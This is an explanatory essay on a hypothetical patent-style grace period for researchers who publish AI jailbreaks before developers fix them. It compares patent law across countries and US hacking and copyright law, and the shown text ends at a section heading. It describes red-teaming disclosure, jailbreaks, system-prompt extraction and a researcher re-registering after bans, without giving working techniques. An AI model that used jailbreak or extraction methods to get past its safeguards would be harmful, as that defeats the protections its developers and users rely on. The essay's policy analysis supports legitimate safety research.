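# Grace periods for early disclosure as a model for protecting researchers who publish AI vulnerabilities before a fix exists

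## What would a grace period for AI flaw disclosure protect?

In patent law, a grace period is a fixed time, one year in the United States, in which inventors can still apply for a patent after publishing their own work. An inventor can present an invention at a conference in May, file in the autumn and still get the patent. People who publish weaknesses in AI models have no close equivalent, and many of them publish before the developer has fixed the weakness. A grace period for AI flaw disclosure would extend the patent idea to them. The proposal is hypothetical so far, and whether it makes sense depends on what these researchers stand to lose.

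A hypothetical researcher, Ines, tests language models through an ordinary paid account. On March 1 she finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a widely used model to answer questions its safeguards should block. She writes to the developer's safety address and gets an automated reply. By mid-April the jailbreak still works, nobody has written back, and she wants to publish. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes similar silence in a real case. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request and received only an automated response.

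Ines could lose her account for publishing. Many leading models run only on the developer's servers, so a ban would also end her other work on that model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these suspensions were.

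The developer could also sue. *The Hacker's Aegis* (Bambauer and Day, 2011) describes how Mike Lynn, a security researcher, found a way to run his own code on Cisco's internet routers. Lynn told Cisco, which issued a patch but did not press its customers to install it. When Lynn prepared a conference talk on the basic idea, leaving out how to exploit it, Cisco used intellectual property law to get a restraining order from a federal judge. Ines, unlike Lynn, would not have waited for a fix. Developers can also put pressure on researchers without going to court. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work, and that some researchers were instructed to redact parts of it. In an interview study published by Lawfare, security researchers described dropping projects or withholding findings because of legal risk. The study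 is qualitative and does not estimate how often this happens.

Also at stake is the bounty, a payment that some companies offer for reports of flaws. These schemes pay only the first person to find and report a flaw, according to Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already resolved. If Ines's jailbreak falls in that area, she probably has to choose between collecting the bounty and publishing her paper.

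Last, she could lose the credit. Once her paper is online, anyone can rerun the test on a second model, write it up more fully and be cited instead of her. Her post has a timestamp, but no office is required to treat it as proof that she was first.

The developer could ban or sue the researcher, and rival researchers could take credit for the finding. The bounty depends on both, since the developer sets its terms and a rival may collect it.

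### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI flaw | Any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of its safety or security policy | A support chatbot shows one customer another customer's address |
| Jailbreak | An input or series of inputs that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent | Ines's input gets answers that the model normally refuses to give |
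| Fix | A change that stops people from exploiting a flaw; a partial fix only makes this harder or rarer | A new filter blocks Ines's input and every variant of it |
| Coordinated disclosure | Reporting a flaw privately to the developer first, and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline | Ines reports in March and publishes once the developer confirms a fix |
| Disclosure deadline | The date after which a reporter will publish whether or not a fix exists | Ines gives the developer 90 days from March 1, so until May 30 |
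| Safe harbor | A law or promise that shields a researcher from legal action or account bans if she meets stated conditions | A developer promises not to sue testers who follow its reporting rules |
| Priority | Recognition as the first to make or disclose a finding, with the credit, reward or right that follows | Two people report the same flaw and the bounty goes to the earlier report |

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately define "flaw" broadly in *FLARE-AI*, a paper that introduces an open-source tool for reporting problems with AI systems. The term covers incidents, which are events that have already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, as well as vulnerabilities and hazards, which are conditions that may lead to an incident. A flaw may or may not involve a malicious user.

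Jailbreaks are the hard case, because publishing one can make it more dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of the scale's four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score on that component, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. If Ines's jailbreak concerned cyberattacks, publishing her paper could therefore be enough to raise its rating.

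CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partially, and that they are expensive or reduce performance. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argues that a period of secrecy benefits society mainly by encouraging an effective patch, so the case for asking researchers to wait is weaker where no patch is possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. If they are right, Ines's problem is mostly that nobody reads her email. If the more pessimistic sources are right, the model may never be fully fixed while it is in use.

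Coordinated disclosure is the standard practice for ordinary software. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, directly or through a coordinating body, and commonly waits a fixed period before publishing, often 90 days, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes. These deadlines may be getting shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, replaces the 90-day deadline in January 2027 with targets of 30 days for the more serious bugs and 45 for the rest.

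In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier relays Kendra Albert's account of how keeping flaws confidential for a limited period began as a compromise. About thirty years ago, one camp held that vendors would repair nothing unless someone exposed them in public, and the vendors answered that exposure helped attackers. Schneier adds his own remark from 2007 that the arrangement stays a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat." Probably the best reason to care what happens to Ines is that developers will have less incentive to answer private reports if early publication becomes too risky for anyone to attempt. But early publication can also do harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more openness than developers now allow, and they still say that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly before a patch.

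### Two meanings of "grace period"

Security researchers already use the phrase "grace period", for something close to the opposite of what patent lawyers mean by it.

In patent law, a grace period protects inventors who disclose an invention before they apply for a patent. In most of the world, the first person to file gets the patent, and anything public before the filing date counts as prior art, the body of earlier knowledge that can defeat an application. Group B+'s *Promoting Transparent Use of the Grace Period* (2015) explains that this includes an article the inventor wrote. The grace period is a window before the filing date in which certain disclosures do not count. Armenia's version, in a table of national laws from WIPO (2025), the UN's intellectual property agency, is broadly typical. The patent office ignores a disclosure from the 12 months before filing if the applicant proves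 that it came from the inventor or from someone who got the information from the inventor.

In vulnerability disclosure, a "grace period" usually means extra time for the vendor before the details are published. Meunier (2007), writing on the blog of a Purdue University security center, asked how long "the grace period before public disclosure" should be and thought it should be short. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the disclosure rules of a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives a grace period of up to 14 more days to a vendor that has just missed the 90-day deadline. This benefits the vendor and requires the person who found the flaw to stay quiet for longer.

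If the developer asked Ines in May for a grace period in the security sense, it would be asking her to hold her paper back into June. But a grace period in the patent sense would start to matter on the day she published. The safest choice is to use "grace period" only for the patent sense and to call the vendor's extra days an "extension."

### A priority shield and a liability shield

What Ines wants has two parts, and either could exist without the other.

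A priority shield would stop anyone who later files, reports or publishes the same flaw from taking the early discloser's credit or reward. Suppose Ines publishes a jailbreak on April 15 and a stranger sends the same one to a bounty program on April 20. Under the shield, the program would treat Ines as the first finder as long as she submitted her own claim before the grace period ended. Bounty programs, flaw registries, and perhaps conferences and journals would have to honor the shield, because they give out the recognition.

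A liability shield would stop the developer from suing a researcher or closing her account for publishing a flaw. The developer would have to honor the shield, and a court would have to enforce it if the developer did not.

A patent grace period protects only the inventor's priority. It determines which publications a patent office ignores when deciding whether an invention is new, not whether the inventor was free to publish. An inventor who reveals an employer's secrets at a conference may still meet the novelty test, but the employer can still sue. Even the protection of priority varies by country. Armenia's rule, as WIPO lists it, covers disclosures that trace back to the inventor, but not those of a rival who reached the same invention independently and published it before the inventor filed. US law covers both, but it disregards the rival's publication only if the inventor had already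 made the invention public.

Patent law's grace period doesn't need to address liability because inventors mostly publish their own work. Ines would be publishing a defect in somebody else's product, and the terms of the account she used to find it probably forbid such testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the research that uncovers jailbreaks. If a grace period protected only her claim to have found the flaw first, she could get undisputed credit, but the developer could still close her account and threaten legal action.

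The liability shield has a separate origin in the safe harbors of computer security. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue people doing good-faith research or penalize their accounts. Good-faith research is testing done to find or correct flaws, carried out so as to avoid harm, and used mainly to improve safety or security. HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programs for other companies, has since published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

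The 2024 proposal would help Ines only if she waited. Researchers would have to report promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would not qualify if she published in mid-April, but she would on May 30, with or without a fix, provided that publishing broke no law. A safe harbor can therefore protect publication before a fix, but only for researchers who first gave the developer a chance to make one. The proposal would not change criminal liability, and it promises no credit or reward.

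### Has anyone proposed this?

No law, company policy or published paper appears to propose applying the patent grace period to AI flaws, or to software flaws in general. Repeated searches of the web and of research preprints, most recently in December 2026, found none, though they could have missed one. Several works come close enough that the comparison would have been easy to make.

The nearest precedent in legal scholarship is Bambauer and Day's analysis of security research through intellectual property law. They proposed immunity from civil intellectual property claims for researchers who follow set rules, which include telling the vendor first, not selling the bug, testing on one's own system and keeping a record. The requirement to test on one's own system would exclude Ines, since she can reach the model only on the developer's servers.

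They also saw no need to offer researchers rights of their own, because people already hunt for bugs out of curiosity, ideology, a wish for reputation and occasionally for money, without the incentives that intellectual property law creates. This argument counts against giving Ines a patent-like right, but much less against giving her a priority shield, because a reputation depends on getting the credit.

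Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest to combining the two concerns. They want an independent clearinghouse to collect jailbreak reports, notify every affected developer under a limited embargo, and then help the finder publish with attribution and a bounty. Finders would get credit and a date after which they may speak, but only if they report the jailbreak and keep to the embargo. The essay makes no provision for someone who has already published.

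According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Chinese regulations have barred researchers since September 2021 from publishing details of flaws in network products until a fix is available. No other law in these sources deals directly with publication before a fix.

Existing reporting systems would also need some changes to run a priority shield. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 of them and found that only two, Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to. Recipients of the reports said they need that information to decide what to handle first. A priority shield would need it too, along with the date the flaw was or will be made public.

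## How does a patent grace period shield an early discloser?

To decide whether an invention is new, a patent examiner compares it with the prior art as it stood on the filing date. The U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents § 102* defines prior art. Section 102(a)(1) covers anything already available to the public, for example through a printed publication, public use or sale. Section 102(a)(2) adds any patent application that someone else filed earlier, if the office later publishes it or grants a patent on it. Patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so an inventor can be denied a patent because of a document she had no way of reading.

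Under section 103, nobody can patent an invention that the prior art would have made obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, even if no prior art matches it exactly.

The US grace period, in section 102(b), keeps an inventor's own paper from counting against her patent application. It also protects her from some of what other people publish or file between her paper and her application.

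### The exceptions in section 102(b)

Congress rewrote section 102 in the America Invents Act of 2011, which moved the United States from favoring the first person to invent to favoring the first inventor to file.

Under Section 102(b)(1)(A), an inventor's own disclosures in the year before her filing date do not count against her. Neither do disclosures in that year by anyone who got the information from her, such as a journalist or a careless colleague.

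Section 102(b)(1)(B) protects an inventor who discloses first from a third party's later disclosure. If she publishes in January and a stranger publishes the same thing in March, the stranger's article is not prior art against her, provided she files within a year of that article. She has to show that she went public first, but not whether the stranger copied her or worked independently.

Section 102(b)(2)(B) also protects an inventor against a rival's patent application. If she made the subject matter public before the rival filed, the rival's application does not count as prior art against her. This exception has no one-year limit of its own, but she still has to file within a year of publishing, because after that her own paper becomes prior art.

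Section 102(b)(2)(A) covers a rival who got the subject matter from the inventor and then filed for a patent on it. It applies whether she had told the public or only the rival.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben independently invent the same battery coating. Ana publishes a paper about it on January 10. Ben, who has not seen the paper, files a patent application on March 1. Ana files hers on June 1 of the same year.

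In the United States, Ana gets the patent if nothing else bars it. Her paper is less than five months old when she files, so it falls within the exception in section 102(b)(1)(A). Ben's application is three months older than hers and would normally block it, but section 102(b)(2)(B) excludes his application as prior art because her paper came out before he filed. Ben gets no patent because Ana's paper was public before March 1 and no exception applies to him, since the paper did not come from him and he had not published anything earlier.

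In Europe, publishing an invention before filing usually prevents anyone from patenting it. Article 54 of the European Patent Convention counts everything public before the filing date as prior art, including the applicant's own work. *The European patent system and the grace period*, a 2022 impact study by the European Patent Office (EPO), describes the narrow exceptions in Article 55. The EPO ignores a disclosure made in the six months before filing if it resulted from an evident abuse against the applicant, or if the applicant displayed the invention at an officially recognized international exhibition. An ordinary research paper fits neither exception.

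The result depends heavily on who does what first. In each row below, Ana files on June 1 and the two inventors work independently.

| What happens before June 1 | Who can get the US patent | Who can get the European patent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana publishes on January 10, Ben files on March 1 | Ana | Nobody |
| Ana publishes on January 10, Ben publishes on March 1 | Ana | Nobody |
| Ben publishes on January 5, Ana publishes on January 10 | Ben, if he files within a year of publishing | Nobody |
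| Nobody publishes, Ben files on March 1 | Ben | Ben |

In the United States, Ana's paper doesn't count against her, and it is also the reason she beats Ben. If she had kept quiet, he would have won in both places. Senator Jon Kyl, who supported the bill, told the Senate that it effectively created a "first to publish" rule, according to the Congressional Record (2011). He also warned that publishing before filing would still prevent patents in Europe and Japan. He advised inventors who wanted protection abroad to file a provisional application first, which is a cheap way to establish a filing date. If Ana had done that on January 9, she could have published the next day and kept her rights in both places.

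### How similar must the two disclosures be?

Ana and Ben invented exactly the same coating, but real rivals usually publish something slightly different. The exceptions remove a rival's disclosure only to the extent that the inventor had already made the same subject matter public.

The MPEP, the manual that US patent examiners follow, gives an example in *Prior Art Exception Under AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(b)(1)(B)*. An inventor publicly discloses elements A, B and C, and someone else then discloses A, B, C and D. The examiner must ignore A, B and C in the later disclosure but can still use D. If Ana's paper described a coating with three layers, and Ben's later article described the same three with a fourth on top, only the fourth layer would count against her. BlueIron's *MPEP § 2153.02* (January 2026), an annotated copy of the manual, has the same example.

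The two disclosures don't need the same wording or form, so an inventor's talk can keep someone else's later article from counting as prior art. Their relative specificity matters more. If Ana's paper describes a copper layer and somebody later writes about metal layers in general, the later article does not count as prior art. The office reasons that Ana should not lose her patent merely because a third party noticed her disclosure and publicized a vaguer version of it. If Ana described metal layers in general and the later article specifies copper, the article remains prior art. So does an article about aluminum if Ana mentioned only copper.

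Under the strictest part of the manual, the exceptions do not apply even where the rival's version contains only "trivial or obvious variations" on what the inventor disclosed. Ana could therefore be denied a patent on what she published. Suppose Ben reads her paper and publishes an aluminum version in March. His article is prior art, and if copper is an obvious substitute for aluminum, section 103 bars her claim to copper. The office's reason for excusing vaguer versions seems to apply equally here, since Ben has again done little more than read her paper and change a detail.

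Kyl described a much broader rule, under which no disclosure by anyone after an inventor's own public disclosure would be prior art against the inventor's US application. The next day Senator Patrick Leahy spoke of "a very strong grace period" in an exchange in the Congressional Record's *America Invents Act* (2011). But Senator Orrin Hatch, the other speaker, described protection against later disclosures of "the same subject matter", which is closer to the office's reading.

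IPWatchdog's *America Invents* (2011), a commentary from the week before the bill became law, argued that Kyl's account contradicted the statute's wording. The office probably has the better argument on the wording, because the exception depends on whether the inventor had already disclosed what the rival's document discloses. Senators' speeches have also been a poor guide to how courts read the act. Leahy told the Senate that private sales would no longer defeat a patent, but the Supreme Court held in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019) that they still can. Kyl's version fits the purpose better, though. A shield is not very strong if a rival can get around it by swapping one metal for another, and rewording a jailbreak is far easier than redesigning a battery.

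### What counts as "publicly disclosed"?

Sections 102(b)(1)(B) and 102(b)(2)(B) protect only an inventor who has "publicly disclosed" the invention. In the leading case on those words, an inventor named Liao offered in November 2016 to sell the HyperDrive, a device that adds ports to a laptop, to the owner of Sanho Corporation. On December 6, Liao's company accepted Sanho's order for 15,000 units. On December 13, another applicant, Kuo, filed for a patent on related circuitry. The patent on Liao's invention, which Sanho came to own, had a priority date of April 27, 2017, more than four months after Kuo's filing.

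A company called Kaijet challenged Sanho's patent, citing Kuo's application as prior art. Sanho replied that the December 6 sale had already made the invention public, so section 102(b)(2)(B) should disqualify Kuo's application. In *Sanho Corp. v. Kaijet Technology International Limited, Inc* (2024), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, disagreed. Congress had written "disclosure" in one place and "publicly disclosed" in another, and the court took the difference to be deliberate. It also reasoned that the exception exists to protect inventors who share their inventions with the public. Liao and Sanho's owner had arranged the sale through private messages, and although they had no confidentiality agreement, nobody had revealed the invention's features to anyone beyond Sanho.

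A private sale can count as prior art against the inventor who made it (*Helsinn*), so it can start the one-year clock for filing, but it gives the inventor no protection against a rival who files the following week (*Sanho*).

The court left open how public a disclosure has to be. Kyl had pointed to the existing test for documents, under which interested people with ordinary skill must be able to find the document with reasonable diligence and understand the essentials of the invention from it without further research. Morrison Foerster's *Private Sales May Not Qualify as Public Disclosure* adds that the court did not consider whether the disclosure must be complete enough for a skilled reader to make the invention. Careful researchers who publish AI flaws often announce that a jailbreak exists but withhold the input that makes it work, and such a disclosure might not meet a strict standard.

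A private report to a vendor would almost certainly not count as a public disclosure. When Ines emailed the developer on March 1, she told one company, in private, without a secrecy agreement, which is roughly what Liao did. If a grace period for AI flaws copied the American wording, her email would give her no priority over a stranger who independently found the same jailbreak and published it on March 20. The email would still help her against someone who got the jailbreak from her, for example through a leak at the developer, because the exceptions for derived disclosures do not require her to have gone public, but she would have to prove the leak.

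Copying the American rule would therefore reward the wrong behavior. Ines would secure her priority by posting the jailbreak on the day she found it, and she would risk losing that priority each week she waited for a reply. Patent law avoids this problem by letting a cautious inventor secure a date through a confidential application to a neutral office. Ines has no such office, and the developer is not a neutral party.

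### Grace periods in other countries

The American rule is unusual. The table shows the position in 2022, as the EPO described it.

| System | Length | Conditions | Does a rival's independent publication, made after the inventor's but before filing, count as prior art? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 months | No declaration | No, if it discloses the same subject matter |
| Japan | 12 months since 2018, previously 6 | The applicant must declare when and how the invention became public | Yes |
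| South Korea | 12 months since 2012, previously 6 | Same kind of declaration as in Japan | Yes |
| Australia | 12 months | No declaration, but people who began using the invention in good faith may continue | Yes |
| China | 6 months | Only for certain exhibitions and academic meetings, disclosure without the applicant's consent, or disclosure in the public interest during an emergency | Yes |
| European Patent Convention | 6 months | Only for evident abuse or an officially recognized international exhibition | Yes |

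The final column matters most for this comparison. As far as the EPO was aware, every national grace period except the American one lets an independent rival's publication defeat the application. If Ana had published in Tokyo on January 10 and Ben had independently published on March 1, she could have excused her own paper with a declaration but not his. The American grace period excuses an inventor's early publication and also gives the inventor priority over independent rivals, which a researcher like Ines would need.

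The declaration in Japan and South Korea lets outsiders look up which publications the office has agreed to ignore. Any publication the applicant leaves off the list counts as prior art. In 2020, after the pandemic began, China added an exception for inventors who first disclose an invention to serve the public interest in an emergency or other extraordinary situation. Of the rules in the table, this one comes closest to protecting people because they had a good reason to publish early.

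A few European countries have a grace period in their national law even though the convention has none. Estonia allows 12 months and requires a declaration. Between 2004 and 2019, its patent office received 898 national applications, and applicants invoked the grace period in only 18 of them.

### People who started using the invention in the meantime

Ana's paper also affects people who never wanted a patent. Suppose a small manufacturer reads it in February, finds no patent on the coating and starts making it. If Ana files in June and gets her patent, the manufacturer may be infringing.

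Some countries grant prior user rights, which let a person who was already using an invention continue after somebody else patents it. Australia gives these rights to people who acted in good faith, even if they learned of the invention from the inventor's own publication. Japan and South Korea deny them to anyone whose knowledge came from the applicant. US law is the least generous to users. They generally need to have started at least a year before the inventor's first disclosure or filing date, whichever came earlier, so nobody can acquire the right during the grace period.

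European negotiators have discussed a "safety net" model that combines a declaration with prior user rights. Under this model, an inventor who published by accident could still get a patent, but inventors would have little reason to publish early on purpose. The talks are ongoing. At a meeting in Munich in February 2026, patent offices and user groups discussed the date from which to count the grace period, possible statement requirements, and how honestly a prior user must have behaved, according to IP Helpdesk's *Global stakeholders discuss substantive patent law harmonisation* (2026).

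### Do grace periods lead to earlier publication?

The main public benefit of a grace period should be that scientists publish sooner. Franzoni and Scellato (2010), in *The grace period in international patent law*, tested this by matching academic patents in the United States and Europe with scientific articles on the same inventions. According to the EPO's summary of their figures, an estimated 27.4% of 299 academic patents first filed in the United States used the grace period. For US patents with no foreign counterpart, the article came out on average 2.8 months after filing, compared with 16.2 months for European patents.

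American and European academics differ in many ways besides patent law, so the grace period can't explain the whole gap. A comparison among the Americans is more informative. When the inventors of a US patent had also filed abroad, the average delay rose to 9.9 months. These inventors had the same grace period at home, but they also had to meet the rules of countries without one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law either, because inventions worth patenting in several countries may also be ones that firms prefer to keep quiet about. It does suggest that the strictest country where an inventor wants a patent largely determines the delay.

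The EPO studied the drawbacks of having no grace period. The survey covered 282 research institutions and 823 companies that had applied for European patents, and most interviews took place in early 2022. Interviewers asked what applicants had done between 2018 and 2020, because earlier surveys had mostly collected opinions.

European universities had the most trouble. They postponed a publication or talk for 12.1% of their European applications, and early disclosure prevented a further 7.8%. For larger European companies, the figures were 2.3% and 0.8%. Universities also said they had missed a chance to develop or commercialize the invention in 71% of the cases where early disclosure prevented an application. US companies lost 7.2%, possibly because the US grace period had made them less careful. The EPO estimated about 10,000 problem cases a year, or roughly 6% of the applications it received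 in 2021. In about half of these cases the applicant had lost the patent, and in the rest had only delayed a disclosure.

Applicants in the survey then said how they would respond to four possible European rules. The percentages are shares of all European applications, so companies that file more applications carry more weight.

| Possible rule | Share from applicants who would use it occasionally or often | Share from applicants who expect significant legal uncertainty |
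|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in the United States | 27.4% | 54.8% |
| With a declaration, as in Japan and South Korea | 16% | 36.6% |
| With prior user rights, as in Australia | 9.1% | 44.1% |
| "Safety net" with both | 9.6% | 38.2% |

These answers are predictions about rules that most European respondents had never worked under, so they deserve less weight than the figures on past behavior. Still, the drop from 27.4% to 9.1% is large, and applicants seem to find a grace period much less attractive when other people may keep using what they published.

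### The case against

The usual objection is that a grace period leaves everyone else unsure what they may use. Without one, a company that reads about an invention may have to wait up to 18 months to find out whether someone has applied to patent it. A 12-month grace period can extend that wait to 30 months, because the inventor may not have filed yet. By the time the inventor files, other people may have repeated the idea many times online, and an examiner may have to work out who copied whom. In a 2014 survey that the EPO cites, over 40% of respondents expected a grace period to raise the cost of litigation and of legal advice on whether a product infringes, while only 1% expected the cost to fall.

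European patent attorneys also doubt that the inventors who most need a grace period would manage to use it. Their professional institute told the EPO that someone who could not file before publishing would probably lose track of the deadline afterwards. The Polish Patent Office's *The Draft Proposal for a Common European Position* contains similar objections, including one contributor's argument that the proposed changes could help companies outside Europe more than those inside it and increase disputes and costs for small firms.

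A writer at Patentology (2022), an Australian patent blog, replied that the EPO had measured perceived uncertainty, probably driven largely by fear of the unknown. On this view, the study strengthens the case for a European grace period. Data from Japan give this view some support. Applicants there invoked the grace period in only about 1.2% of applications in 2019, even after the government had doubled its length. Research institutions invoked it much more often, in 9.6% of their applications between 2015 and 2018, so the applicants most likely to use it were the ones it should help.

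The Japanese figures can't settle the question, because Japan requires a declaration and many of its companies also want patents in Europe and China, where early publication would ruin their chances. If Europe changed its rule, companies would have less reason to avoid publishing early, and use of the grace period would probably rise everywhere. The reply is therefore more convincing for a grace period with a declaration than for the American version.

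The objection would also be weaker for AI flaws if the researcher got only credit or a bounty, because a developer could read Ines's paper and build a filter immediately without infringing anything. The uncertainty would fall mainly on bounty programs. A program that paid a stranger in April would have to wait until the grace period ended to be sure that Ines wouldn't claim the same reward based on an earlier publication.

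## What legal risks does a researcher run by publishing before a fix?

When Ines finds a jailbreak and publishes it, the law treats the two acts differently. Hacking statutes mostly concern testing, as do most government protections for researchers. A company that wants to stop the paper usually has to rely on other laws, such as copyright or confidentiality law. Ines could therefore face a claim over her testing or a court order against her paper, even if the other act causes her no legal trouble.

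### Testing and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. A separate provision covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer by knowingly sending code or commands. Companies can also sue under the act, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

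Ines pays for her account, so she had permission to use the model, though probably not to attack it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because liability depends on whether someone may access that part of the system, whatever their reason. It left open whether a company can put part of a system off limits by contract alone or needs a technical barrier. If a contract is enough, a clause against testing safeguards could still put Ines at legal risk.

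If the developer closed Ines's account and told her to stay away, opening another one to see whether the jailbreak still worked would be considerably riskier than her original testing. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses, and the court held that this later access was unauthorized.

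In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research in roughly the usual way, as careful testing whose results are used mainly to promote safety. But it covers only security flaws, and the researcher must access the computer solely for testing. The policy does not require the researcher to tell the vendor first or wait for a fix. A prosecutor could still question whether posting a working jailbreak promoted safety, so how the researcher publishes could matter even though the policy is about testing.

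The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and a developer can still sue under the CFAA. The policy also emphasizes security, which may exclude some AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that existing protections may not cover researchers who test models for discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images, because this work is not necessarily about "security" or "safety". Ines faces less of this risk than someone who studies bias, because a jailbreak defeats a safeguard and is easier to describe as a security flaw.

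### Section 1201 and the petition for AI research

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Copyright covers software, so the ban can apply to security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One covers good-faith security research, but the researcher must have lawfully acquired the device she tests or have permission from the owner of the computer. Ines meets neither condition, since the model runs on the developer's servers.

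In 2023, a petitioner named Weiss asked for a new exemption so that researchers could study bias in generative AI models. In a memo of their meeting with the Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council (an industry coalition) and a group of academics supported a broader exemption for good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI, whether or not it concerned security or safety. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also wrote to the Office in favor of protecting AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

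In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But supporters had to show that section 1201 was hindering the research, and the Office concluded that it was not. Developers control who uses their servers, and they could keep suspending researchers' accounts even if the Librarian granted the exemption.

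The Office also doubted that the research involved circumvention. Supporters had described three kinds of barrier, and the Office considered each separately.

Account requirements can be access controls, and hacking a login system could violate section 1201. But the researchers were logging in with valid credentials, which most district courts that have considered the question have held is not circumvention, even if the user has no authorization. The Office applied the same reasoning to a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, though it said it did not approve of the practice.

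Rate limits, which restrict how often a user can send requests, do not control access in the statute's sense, because an access control requires the user to supply something, such as a password. A rate limit only requires her to slow down, so a researcher who spaces out her requests is more or less complying with it.

The Office found that safeguards against harmful answers, the most important category for someone like Ines, also do not effectively control access, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get past them. The evidence did not suggest that a model processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt. Any consequences for the researcher come from how the developer interprets its own terms of service.

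The Office found no sign that section 1201 had deterred anyone in either of two cases that supporters cited. In the first, a study left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. In the second, described in an article, Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned a researcher, who opened new accounts and finished the project. The Office also found no project in the safe harbor paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues that researchers had dropped because of the statute. The paper's statement that legal safe harbors would not prevent account suspensions also supported the refusal.

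This standard is hard to meet, because a researcher who drops a project for fear of being sued rarely leaves a record of which statute worried her. The Office said supporters did not necessarily need to produce a threatening letter. But it already doubted a lawsuit could succeed, so it gave a lot of weight to the lack of concrete examples. It also worried that an exemption could imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

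The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. NTIA thought a researcher who used a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives its model, would be circumventing an access control. It also gave more weight than the Office did to academics who said section 1201 discouraged their work.

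A court could side with NTIA, and at least one company has brought such a claim. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under both section 1201 and the CFAA over alleged attempts to extract the tool's system prompt. Pathway was not a safety researcher, but neither statute limits these claims to suits against competitors.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which hosts the Hacking Policy Council, called the Office's reasoning good news. If a developer threatened Ines with section 1201 over an ordinary jailbreak, she could now cite the Office's analysis. But the center stressed that the decision is not an exemption. Researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security probably still violate section 1201, and the analysis gives no protection under the CFAA. The center added that the Justice Department had said it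 was exploring CFAA protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the timetable for the next set of exemptions, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office has grouped the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file their first comments by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22. The Office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the exemption for security research will probably continue.

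It is less clear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. In an investor newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) names captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair among the classes. He mentions none for testing AI models, but he does not list all ten. The only passage on AI he quotes from the Copyright Office's notice is about compiling training data.

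A new petition would also face an objection that the Office did not need to resolve in 2024. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that the user could already lawfully access. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, wrote that she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of running the models, which could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. The objection would not apply to a researcher who downloads an open-weight model and tests it on her own computer.

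### Publishing and section 1201

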